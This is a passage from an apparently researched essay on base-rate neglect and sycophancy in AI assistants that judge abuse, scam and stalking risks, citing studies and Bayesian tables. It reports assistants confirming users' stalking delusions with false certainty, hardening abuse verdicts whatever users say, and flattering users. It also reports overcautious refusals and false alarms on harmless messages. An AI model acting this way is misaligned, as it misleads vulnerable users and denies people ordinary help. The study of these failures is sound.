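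When both people were women, GPT found abuse in about 70 of the 475 stories and Llama in about 190. Nobody established which stories really described abuse, so the spread does not show which model is right. GPT missed at least 120 cases if the true number is 190, and Llama raised at least 120 false alarms if it is 70.

The prompt may also have raised all the rates, because it described each model as an expert in identifying abusive behaviour and labelled one of the two people the perpetrator. People who ask an assistant whether a partner is abusive usually don't include either detail.

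### Prevalence or bias?

All four models found abuse less often when a man wrote about a woman than when a woman wrote about a man. The gap was 4.0 percentage points for GPT and 3.4 for Grok, or about 19 and 16 stories. For Gemini and Llama it was under one point, or about 4 and 2 stories. Llama's answers about the partner's motives differed more. It identified an intent to exert power and control in 32% of the stories when a woman wrote about a man, but 22% when a man wrote about a woman.

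Prama and colleagues call this a "digital double standard", in which men with female partners may need stronger evidence before a model recognises that they are being abused. Bayes' rule also requires stronger evidence for a rarer harm. In the CDC survey, 5.2% of American women and 2.3% of men had experienced violence or stalking by a partner in the past year, so a woman's prior odds are about 2.3 times a man's. If an ambiguous story is equally strong evidence from a woman or a man, the posterior odds should differ by the same factor. A model that answers yes above a fixed probability would then answer yes to more of the women.

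Real prevalence does not explain the whole pattern, however. The CDC's rates differ by the sex of the victim, but the models' answers depended more on the sex of the partner. All four models found abuse at least as often when a man wrote about a man as when a woman did. GPT and Grok answered as if men were more likely than women to be abusive. Gemini and Llama had their highest rates for same-sex couples, which neither the CDC's figures nor that assumption would predict. (Gemini's published results for two women and for two men are identical on all ten measures, which may be an error.)

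There are also reasons to give the prior less weight here. The models had to say whether a post described violence, and if the writer's partner hit them, the answer is yes regardless of either person's gender. The rates for all adults may be the wrong prior for people who have already told strangers that a partner mistreats them. Prama and colleagues note that men face particular barriers to seeking help, so a man who does post may have had a stronger reason to. Gender can also change the evidence itself, since the same threat may be more dangerous from a much larger person.

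Both prevalence and bias could therefore contribute to the gap, and yes-or-no answers can't separate them. Asking for probabilities instead would help, because a shift in the odds by a factor far larger than 2.3 would be hard to justify from the CDC's rates. A lower probability need not lead to different advice, though. Suggesting a helpline burdens a man as little as it does a woman, so the threshold for doing so is equally low for both.

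### What a scam warning is worth

Scams are easier to study because researchers can collect messages whose purpose they know, or write their own. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 synthetic scam messages mixed with legitimate ones. It missed 7.3% of the scams and flagged 17.2% of the legitimate messages. Chan and Chan call these results preliminary and do not report how many messages they used. Developers have also released much stronger models since then. The two error rates are still useful for estimating how likely a flagged message is to be a scam, which also depends on how common scams are.

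Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 messages are scams. With these error rates, the model would flag 4,635 scams and 860 honest messages, so 84% of its warnings would be right. Now suppose only 100 of the 10,000 are scams. The model would flag about 93 scams and 1,703 honest messages, so about 5% of its warnings would be right. The share falls, even though the error rates are the same, because the second case has 99 honest messages for every scam.

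Chan and Chan then added retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of confirmed scams for relevant examples and puts them in the prompt. The model now missed 5.8% of the scams and flagged 3.5% of the legitimate messages. The table shows the share of warnings that would be right at three base rates.

| Share of messages that are scams | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 96% |
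| 10% | 37% | 75% |
| 1% | 5% | 21% |

Retrieval raised the likelihood ratio of a warning from about 5 to about 27 and removed four-fifths of the false alarms. But if 1 message in 100 is a scam, nearly four in five of the remaining warnings would still be wrong. The model can learn from the retrieved examples what scams look like, but not how common they are.

The base rate of scams depends on how messages reach the model. If a phone checks every incoming text, 1% or fewer might be scams. Among texts that people paste into a chatbot because they look odd, the share is probably much higher. A false-positive rate that would be too high for the phone's filter could therefore be acceptable in the chatbot.

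A high false-positive rate narrows the possible explanations for a model's warnings, but doesn't by itself prove base rate neglect. Suppose a model assigns a 1% prior probability to a message being a scam, and flags a message only when it is more likely than not to be one. Every message it flags must then have a likelihood ratio of at least 99. If the model weighs the evidence correctly, it can flag no more than about 1% of honest messages. A model that flags 17.2% of them must be overrating the evidence, using a higher prior, or warning people at probabilities well below 50%.

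A 5% chance of a scam may still justify a small precaution, such as ringing the bank on the number printed on the card. But replying "this is a scam" would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

### Which harmless messages?

A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless messages in the test. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) asked models whether a text looked like a scam, using a prompt close to what a worried person might type. They tested the prompt on 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit and on a large collection of ordinary conversations. Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the ordinary conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams, and the service that ran it also refused to evaluate nearly 4% of them because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. Mistral Fraud, which its developer had trained specifically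 to detect fraud, flagged 60.2% of the ordinary conversations.

Ordinary conversations are an easy test because few of them resemble a message from a bank. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) used harmless Korean dialogues that included financial consultations and simulated calls from police officers to citizens. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 351 of the 1,426 dialogues, and GPT-4o flagged 38. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained on labelled cases flagged 4 each. The two commercial models are now old, but their results show how much false-positive rates can differ between models on the same material.

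Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested harmless conversations that resemble scams even more closely. Their detector splits the work between several language model calls, including one that checks the sender's contact details and another that keeps a running summary of the conversation. It caught 126 of 128 scam conversations and flagged 4 of 150 harmless ones, most of which came from collections of everyday dialogue.

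The researchers then wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin the way scams do, with a bank's fraud alert, a recruiter's message or a relative asking for money. The detector flagged 5 of them, or 6.6%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

The table collects these results. Its last column shows what share of warnings would be right if 1 in 100 conversations or messages were scams. Entries marked "at most" are calculated as if the detector missed no scams.

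| Detector | Harmless material | Wrongly flagged | Warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (Lu and Butler) | Ordinary conversations | 0.5% | 65% |
| Mistral Fraud (Lu and Butler) | Ordinary conversations | 60.2% | at most 2% |
| GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) | Consultations, everyday talk, police calls | 2.7% | at most 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Kim and colleagues) | Consultations, everyday talk, police calls | 24.6% | at most 4% |
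| Multi-call detector (Adnan and colleagues) | Mostly everyday dialogue | 2.7% | 27% |
| Multi-call detector (Adnan and colleagues) | Conversations that resemble scams | 6.6% | 13% |

The last two rows describe the same detector, but replacing everyday dialogue with scam-like conversations halves the share of its warnings that would be right. People rarely ask an assistant about an obviously innocent chat, so the lower figure is probably closer to what users would experience.

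These rates also depend on the instructions given to a model, so none of them is a fixed property of the model itself. Adnan and colleagues tried two simpler detectors, each of which read a whole conversation in one call to the same underlying model. One flagged 2 of the 150 harmless conversations and the other flagged 10.

Wrong-number messages led to both missed scams and false alarms. The models in Lu and Butler's study missed wrong-number scams more often than any other kind. In Adnan and colleagues' study, wrong-number messages accounted for all 4 false alarms among the 150 harmless conversations and 2 of the 5 false alarms among the scam-like ones. A text such as "Hi, is this Anna?" contains almost no evidence either way, so a sound estimate should stay close to the base rate of scams among such texts from strangers, which a model can't infer from the wording alone.

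People also have trouble recognising harmless messages. Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people, who correctly identified the scams 73.5% of the time but recognised the harmless conversations as safe only 49.5% of the time. More than a fifth of all answers were "not sure". The participants knew they were judging possible scams, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at home.

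### Users who feel threatened

There have been far fewer experiments on stalking. The closest tests use simulated users whose fears are symptoms of mental illness. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a vulnerable user, a second was the chatbot under test, and a third scored the chatbot's replies. The user profiles combined five vulnerabilities with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to validate a harmful belief. Users with the psychosis profile perceived threats and found special significance in ordinary things, as someone might with a grey car that keeps reappearing.

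The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. The scoring model rated concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), as well as specific failures, including validation of harmful beliefs. Concerning behaviour was highest with the psychosis and mania profiles. It increased as conversations went on, and increased faster with those two profiles than with the others. The scores were lower when the simulated user had the same aims but was psychologically healthy.

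The chatbots differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest average. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The scoring was reasonably reliable by the standards of such judgements. The automated scores for single turns correlated at 0.49 with clinicians' ratings, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.41. But the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the scores do not measure how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use. Measuring that would require records of real conversations. The scores suggest that some chatbots reinforce a frightened user's interpretation, but because they cover whole profiles rather than particular beliefs, they do not measure how often a chatbot would confirm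 that someone is being followed.

The scores would rise this way if the chatbot treated every new sign as independent confirmation. Repeated sightings of the grey car, for example, are not independent, so a chatbot that gave each one full weight would become too certain. But a sycophantic chatbot would produce the same rise without estimating any probability.

This kind of test can detect only one of the two possible errors, because it counts the user's fears as symptoms. A woman with a real stalker could type many of the same messages, and a chatbot that doubted everyone might score well on the test but fail her badly. To measure both errors, researchers would need pairs of simulated users who begin with the same account, with only one user in each pair in danger. They could then see whether the chatbot asks questions that would distinguish them, such as whether anyone else has seen the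 man or whether he has ever contacted the user.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. It used 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security adapted from Reddit posts, and experts wrote a scoring guide for each. The researchers collected 40,500 answers from 18 models and used another model to score them. The average score was 82%. Scam questions had the highest average, at 88%, and harassment questions, which included stalking, averaged 82%. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%, and the researchers examined what was wrong with some of them.

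Models answering one question about stalking dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation, although the threat was credible. A model in another case called an account login "incredibly alarming" without considering innocent explanations, such as a family sharing the account. Some models advised apparently calm users to be "hyper-vigilant".

These are examples, and the paper does not report how often each kind of error occurred. The scoring guides reward correct facts and suitable advice, and the models did not have to estimate how likely a danger was. A high score on HelpBench therefore shows that a model gives good safety advice, which it could do without weighing the base rate.

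### Missing warnings

Some of the strongest evidence that models do too little comes from cases where the danger is clear. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, trackers, shared accounts and similar tools to monitor or harass someone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about this abuse from online forums and published research. They then put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for people experiencing partner abuse.

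Experts graded 268 answers and rated 86% of them (81% according to the paper's introduction) as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. About 60% lacked an important safety warning. The most commonly omitted warnings were to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence (88 times) and that changing a device or account could make the abuse worse (80 times). The specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones.

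The researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that the user was a victim of partner abuse and asked for solutions that would put her safety first, so the model did not need to recognise the abuse or estimate its probability. Its failures were in deciding what to do. For example, removing spyware without a safety plan could provoke a violent partner and do more harm than good. The researchers also asked 114 survivors to rate answers, and in their comments the survivors mentioned the fear of making things worse 72 times.

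In the same study, ten answers listed static on calls, strange texts or pop-up advertisements as signs of spyware. The researchers, some of whom help survivors in specialist technology clinics, have not found these to be reliable signs. Phones without spyware also have noisy calls and pop-ups, so the likelihood ratio for these signs is probably close to 1. A user who believed such an answer could take a bad connection as proof that her phone was infected.

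A more useful sign is that an abuser knows an unusual amount about what someone does on their phone. The experts recorded 21 cases where an answer should have mentioned this but did not. A model that gives too much weight to poor evidence and too little to good evidence raises false alarms and also misses real dangers, and a correct base rate would not fix either error.

All four models in this study are now old, and the researchers did not use reasoning modes. Newer models may well give better warnings. But the HelpBench results from 2026 show a similar failure. Most models explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that removing it suddenly could trigger violence.

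### Abuse that the user does not name

A model may also need to detect a danger the user has not asked about, as with the woman who wants help apologising to her boyfriend for refusing to let him track her phone. Chang and colleagues sent seven models versions of her request in nine languages and collected 504 replies from each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the apology letter. The other five models wrote it in 30% of their replies in English and 80% in Chinese.

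One of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, declined 84% of the English requests but only 2% of the Chinese ones. The woman described the same demand in both languages. Because her message already described pressure to accept tracking, a different base rate of abuse among Chinese speakers could hardly justify such a large difference.

The five models often described the boyfriend's behaviour as a problem but wrote the letter anyway. Advice accompanying 67% of their letters called his behaviour control, manipulation or something similar. Zhang and Coston found a similar mismatch between models' explanations and their code.

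The boyfriend's stated reason also affected how often the five models declined. They declined in 45% of replies when he spoke only of love, and in 67% when he said that he wanted to look after her and keep her safe. When he said that a former partner had cheated on him, the rate was also 45%.

Chang and colleagues did not include a harmless version of the request, such as one from a woman who enjoys sharing her location with her boyfriend and wants to apologise for forgetting to switch it back on after a trip. Without such a case, a model that refused to write any letter about location sharing would get a perfect score for refusals. The results show that two models reliably protected the woman in the original request, but not whether they could distinguish her relationship from a healthy one.

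### How to vary only the prevalence

A more direct test of base rate neglect would keep the details of a case fixed and vary only how common the danger is, but none of these experiments does this. Prama and colleagues come closest, because they kept each story the same and changed the genders, which are linked to different rates of abuse. But gender can also affect what the details mean, and the models did not give probabilities.

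Researchers could give a model the story of the grey car and add that a local helpline had looked into the cases of 1,000 people with similar worries. Depending on the version, the helpline would have found that 10, 100 or 300 of them were being followed. The model would estimate the probability that the woman in the story is being followed. Each version would use a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

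Nobody needs to know whether she is really in danger, or how strong the evidence is. As in the problem about Jack, the likelihood ratio is the same in every version and cancels out. Moving from a base rate of 1% to one of 10% should multiply the posterior odds by 11, and moving from 1% to 30% should multiply them by about 42. The weight that a model gives to the base rate is w in this equation:

log(posterior odds) = log(likelihood ratio) + w × log(prior odds)

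Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. A model that ignored the base rate would have a w of 0, and partial neglect would fall in between. Suppose that the model's estimate is 20% when the helpline's figure is 10 in 1,000. Its other estimates should then be:

| Helpline's figure | Base rate fully used (w = 1) | Half weight (w = 0.5) | Base rate ignored (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
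| 100 in 1,000 | 73% | 45% | 20% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 91% | 62% | 20% |

One control would be a story with no details. The model's estimate should then match the helpline's figure, which would confirm that it had read and understood the number. Another control would replace the rate with an irrelevant number, such as how many of the 1,000 callers had rung on a Monday. If that number also moved the estimate, the model would be anchoring on whatever figure it saw rather than using a base rate.

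Asking for a percentage might prompt a model to treat the story as a textbook exercise, so some versions should end with an ordinary question, such as "Is he following me?" Reviewers who did not know which base rate the model had seen could then record whether the reply called the man a stalker and what it advised. As the rate falls, the model should become more cautious about calling him a stalker, but it should still advise noting down the number plate, because even a 20% chance of danger is far above the 2% threshold for such a small precaution.

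A further version could test whether a model uses a base rate that nobody has stated. Suppose a user pastes in the same text message, purportedly from their bank, in two cases. In the first, the user mentions that the bank sends about 100 texts a year, and in the second, about two. If fraudsters send the same number of fake texts in both cases, and the wording is equally typical of the bank's real messages, the odds that this one is fake are 50 times higher in the second case. A model that gave a 10% chance of fraud in the first case should give about 85% in the second.

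## Evidence from real conversations with AI assistants

Records of real conversations show what users wrote themselves, sometimes over hundreds of messages, and how the assistant replied. In an experiment, a researcher writes the frightened message. But someone reading a transcript of a real conversation can rarely check the facts. If an assistant tells a woman that her husband is dangerous, the reader cannot tell from the transcript whether he is.

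### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. One scale, "reality distortion potential", covers replies that could give the user a false picture of the facts. Two others cover users who let the assistant make their moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Opus also described what happened in each conversation, a program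 grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster.

About one in 1,300 of all conversations (0.076%, or about 1,140) had severe potential to distort reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The reality scale measures unjustified confidence, because Opus could not verify the facts. Some of the scale's instructions nearly address base rates. An assistant gets the best rating if it tells a user with headaches that brain tumours are statistically less common than other causes and recommends seeing a doctor. It gets a "moderate" rating if it accepts clicking sounds and a flickering screen as telltale signs that a neighbour is spying through the television. But the instructions also list specific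 numerical probabilities among the possible signs of overconfidence, so an assistant that correctly calculated a 7.5% chance of danger might get a worse rating for saying so.

### Strangers and spouses

In one cluster that Opus rated severe, users suspected that people were watching or targeting them. The assistant told them they were right over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN", "100% certain" and "this is stalking". It treated technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences of timing as proof. The users' suspicions grew into accounts of organised stalking by relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence services, and the assistant rarely or inconsistently questioned these accounts.

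Some of these users may have had a stalker, since stalking is fairly common. A coordinated campaign by several organisations is presumably much rarer, so it needs much stronger evidence. Glitches and coincidences happen to almost everyone, whether or not they are being targeted, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An assistant that calls them proof has misjudged the evidence, even if the user turns out to be right. The users also took each confirmation as further proof, although the assistant knew only what they had told it. An assistant would give such replies if it neglected a low base rate or if it overrated weak evidence, and we cannot tell which from a cluster summary.

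The other cluster closest to this subject concerns marriages. Over 15 to more than 100 exchanges, the assistant agreed with users that their spouses were abusive or manipulative, calling the behaviour "textbook abuse" or "definitely DV" (domestic violence). It also made confident claims about the spouses' motives and fixed character traits after hearing only one side. Opus rated this cluster moderate, so the 0.076% does not include these conversations.

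A low base rate is a weaker objection here, because many of these spouses may well have been abusive. The problem is the certainty, since no evidence with a finite likelihood ratio can raise a probability to 100%.

Some users in this cluster added context in a spouse's defence or expressed mixed feelings. The assistant typically took this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse. Victims do sometimes play down what has happened to them, but Bayes' rule limits how far this reasoning can go:

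P(abuse) = P(defence) × P(abuse | defence) + P(no defence) × P(abuse | no defence)

The current probability is a weighted average of the two values it could move to depending on the user's reply, so they can't both be higher. An assistant that becomes more certain whatever the user writes is therefore not weighing evidence. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of abuse at 60%, expects half of such users to defend their spouse, and would raise the chance to 70% if this user did. It must then lower the chance to 50% if she doesn't.

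In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They report that some of these users ended relationships, moved home or confronted the people they suspected. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

### The classifier's own base rate

A classifier that searches for something this rare has the same problem as an assistant that looks for stalkers. If Opus wrongly rated a hypothetical 0.05% of the other conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 flags would be false, or roughly two-thirds. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, only 13% would be false. Sharma and colleagues did not measure this rate, so the true share is unknown.

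The researchers compared Opus with a person who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier thought severe, which makes it easier to test whether Opus recognises such cases but leaves few ordinary conversations for measuring false alarms. Even if Opus raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, some 80 times the rate that the study reports.

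The screening step probably removed many potential false alarms. For 750 to remain, Opus would have to be wrong about roughly one in 150 of the conversations it read, which is plausible for a classifier that disagreed with a person on a quarter of ratings. But most of those disagreements were by a single level, so many of the conversations wrongly rated "severe" would be "moderate" rather than harmless. The screening model also discarded some conversations it should have kept. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales.

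The 0.076% is also a share of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software. To estimate how often Claude wrongly confirms a fear, a researcher would need to know how many users expressed one, but the study does not count them. If 1% of users had asked about someone who might be a danger to them, and all the severe cases came from that group, the rate within it would be 7.6%.

The 8% for relationships and lifestyle includes people who had Claude write their messages to a date or decide what they should do next, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misjudges partners either. Across the whole sample, handing over decisions in this way was more common than distorted facts. The clusters about it came from 13,172 conversations, and those about distorted reality came from 7,200.

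Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has a more useful denominator. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 25% of the conversations about relationships. One common form was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Another was helping users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness, so the 25% does not measure the rate of false alarms about abuse.

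The researchers checked only a small subset of the grader's decisions by hand, but false positives would distort a rate of 25% much less than one of 0.076%. For two-thirds of these flags to be wrong, the grader would need a false-positive rate of roughly 18%.

### Delusional spirals and press reports

Other researchers have started with users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 such users, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged.

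Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 78% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic, one above 70% and the other above 80%. The category is broad and includes messages that restate what the user has said to show understanding, as a good listener also does. These made up 36% of the chatbots' messages. It is harder to excuse the 37.5% of messages in which the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance.

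Only three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them. Delusions about scientific discoveries and conscious chatbots were three times as common, so the logs contain little direct evidence about fear of stalkers. But the logs do fit a pattern found elsewhere. Most reality-distortion clusters in the Claude study involved beliefs that grew more extreme during the conversation, and chatbots also behaved worse over time with simulated users who had persecutory beliefs.

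The logs cannot show how risky sycophancy is, because Moore and colleagues chose users who had already come to harm and did not include a comparison group. If chatbots are just as sycophantic towards users who stay well, sycophancy does not predict which users will become deluded. The researchers warn that many of the behaviours also occur in ordinary conversations.

Some of the 19 had told their stories to journalists, whose reporting corroborated events described in the logs. Such corroboration is the main value of press accounts, including those about marriages that broke down or users who became convinced that someone was stalking them. These accounts can show that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens, because reporters are more likely to hear from people whose lives went wrong than from people who were correctly told by a chatbot not to worry about a neighbour.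 They also can't show that a marriage would have survived without the chatbot. When only one spouse talks to the reporter, readers can't tell whether the chatbot misjudged the other.

### Advice for people leaving violent partners

Assistants also make the opposite error with real users. In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) searched two existing collections of English-language conversations for people who were ending a relationship. They found that the assistants' advice put people at risk of harm, particularly those leaving violent partners. One of the researchers told the online magazine Service95 that people asked about every stage, from how to recognise that a partner was wrong for them to whether it was acceptable to break up by text.

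Ordinary breakup advice can be dangerous for someone with a violent partner. Meeting in person to explain the decision kindly suits most couples, but it could warn a violent man that his partner is about to leave and put her alone in a room with him. If she has already mentioned the violence, an assistant that gives this advice is in effect relying on the base rate for breakups and disregarding what she said.

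But an assistant could give the same reply out of ignorance. When Prakash and colleagues told GPT-4o outright that a user was a victim of partner abuse, it still left out important safety warnings. The breakup study is also exploratory. It provides evidence that assistants give dangerous advice, but not of how often they do so or whether they had underestimated the violence.

The Claude records also include people in such danger. In one cluster of highly vulnerable users, people described current domestic violence, strangulation and unsafe homes. If Claude became reluctant to call any behaviour abusive on one person's word, it would make fewer false accusations but might let some of these users down. The instructions for the reality scale are of little help in finding such failures, because they include an example in which an assistant encourages a user's fear that her husband is poisoning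 her, but none in which it talks someone out of a justified fear of a partner.

### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

Myra Cheng, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that she and her colleagues began to study sycophancy after noticing that people around them were asking AI for relationship advice and were sometimes misled because it took their side "no matter what". If assistants do this, they could confirm a user's fears without misjudging the probability of danger.

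*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and several open models, with human judgements. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault in a quarrel. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged at fault, and the models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

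These figures show a strong general tendency to take the user's side, but they concern actions rather than beliefs about danger. An assistant could approve of a woman's decision to avoid a man at her gym without believing that he was following her. The 51% could also arise without any tendency to please users. If the forum finds most writers blameless, a model that relied heavily on that base rate would wrongly affirm many of the 2,000 writers judged to be at fault.

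Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a version that disapproved of their actions. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly. The study had no neutral version because participants in earlier tests often took neutral replies as approval.

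The sycophantic replies were also less likely to address the other person's point of view. This could lead directly to errors about probability, because a reply that omits the reasons a harmless man might take the same road as the woman leaves out half of the likelihood ratio.

The Claude records also suggest sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had Opus sort the reality-distortion clusters by cause, and the most common was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. But ignoring a base rate was not among the reported causes, so this sorting could not have revealed base rate neglect even if it was widespread. Users gave the conversations in these clusters a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying because developers use such ratings in training.

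Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and in 9% of the others. An objection alone is not evidence about a partner, so a model that changes its estimate in response to one is probably being sycophantic. However, some users pushed back by adding many new details from their side, which can justify a new estimate. Users may also object more often in the cases that are hardest to judge.

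Sycophancy explains other evidence less well. In the cluster about marriages, the assistant hardened its verdict when some users defended their spouses, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have softened it. In the medical studies, GPT-4 greatly overestimated the heart patient's risk after a positive test, although no user had expressed a view. Sycophancy probably explains much of what happens in long conversations with frightened users, but models can overestimate a danger without it.

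### Asking from the other side

Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking the same question from the suspected person's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines moral sycophancy as siding with the user in a conflict, whichever side the user is on. A model that does this will contradict itself when asked from both sides, so researchers can detect it without knowing who was at fault.

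*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a careful way to run such a test. The researchers wrote up disputes, such as those over an overhanging tree, an inheritance or the custody of a child, and gave each party's account of the same facts. They swapped the labels "me" and "them" and, separately, the order of the accounts. The rest of the text stayed the same, so if the verdict changes with the labels, the model is responding to who is asking.

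This could be combined with the helpline test, in which the prompt includes a base rate that the researcher varies. Suppose that a model reads about the woman and the grey car, with a likelihood ratio of 8, and that the user is either the woman or the driver. Suppose also that a sycophantic model multiplies the odds of stalking by 4 when she asks and divides them by 4 when he does, and that a model that neglects the base rate starts from even odds. Their estimates of the chance that he is following her would be:

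| Model | 1% base rate, she asks | 1% base rate, he asks | 10% base rate, she asks | 10% base rate, he asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47% | 47% |
| Sycophancy only | 24% | 2% | 78% | 18% |
| Base rate neglect only | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Both | 97% | 67% | 97% | 67% |

A model shows base rate neglect if its estimate stays the same when the base rate changes, and sycophancy if its estimate changes depending on who is asking. Real conversations usually show only one combination of base rate and asker, since the man being discussed almost never sends the same assistant his version. A single reply of 89% or 97% could therefore come from several combinations of the two errors.

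The test needs to account for who is asking, because that can itself be evidence. A man who worries that he has frightened a neighbour may be less likely than average to be a stalker, which would justify a somewhat lower estimate when he asks. A bystander's version with the same facts would provide a baseline. Researchers could also keep the woman as the user but have her write that she is probably imagining things. A sycophantic model would then tend to reassure her, while a model that only neglected the base rate would still warn her.

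Sycophancy and misjudged probability may overlap in a model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models give identical content different weight depending on its source, and treats sycophancy as one sign of a broader process by which they update their beliefs. Some of this weighting is reasonable. A woman's belief that a man is following her is testimony, and she may have noticed more than she wrote down. An assistant that adopts her conclusion may be flattering her, or it may be neglecting the base rate, as most people do when they rely on the witness in the taxi-cab problem.

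## Prompting and tool-based remedies

The easiest way to change how an assistant judges danger is to change its instructions. A user can add a sentence to a question, and a developer can add one to the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A model has to have the base rate, use it, and combine it correctly with the evidence, and each remedy addresses only some of these requirements. Most tests of the remedies used exam-style questions, forecasts or simulated patients, and none used questions about stalkers or abusive partners.

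### Warning the model about the bias

In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three models on 205 multiple-choice questions, each designed to trigger one kind of bias. Forty of the questions involved base rates. In a general warning, the researchers told the model to define cognitive bias and look for it in the decision. In a specific warning, they told it to do the same for the base rate fallacy. In some runs, they also let the model choose "I am not sure". The results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced all three models.

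When LLaMA3-70B could answer "not sure", its error rate on the 40 base-rate questions fell from 85% to 47.5% with the general warning and 40% with the specific one. The full counts are less impressive:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4 | 34 | 2 |
| General warning | 4 | 19 | 17 |
| Specific warning | 7 | 16 | 17 |

The general warning removed 15 errors but added no right answers, because the model answered "not sure" 15 more times. The specific warning removed 18 errors and added three right answers. Excluding "not sure" answers, the share of wrong answers fell only from 89% to 83% with the general warning and to 70% with the specific one.

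The warnings helped more when the models could not answer "not sure". LLaMA3-70B got 6 questions right without a warning, 21 with the general warning and 14 with the specific one. GPT-4's score rose from 7 to 24 with the general warning and to 21 with the specific one. With the general warning, LLaMA3-70B made 19 errors whether or not it could abstain, so its "not sure" answers seem mostly to have replaced right ones.

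If a woman says she has seen the same grey car three times, a model that replies "I am not sure" is being honest, but it hasn't told her that coincidence is the likelier explanation or that she should write down the number plate.

A warning may prompt a model to use the base rate, but it doesn't supply one. It could also make a model discount evidence too heavily. Every question in this study contained a trap, so a model that discounted every vivid detail could have scored well but later dismissed a woman's strong evidence of a stalker.

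Long warnings can make models' answers worse. When Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of the classic findings on how people misjudge gambles and told them to avoid those mistakes, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. They tested this on only three questions about gambles, so the effect on base rate neglect may differ.

### Assigning a rational role

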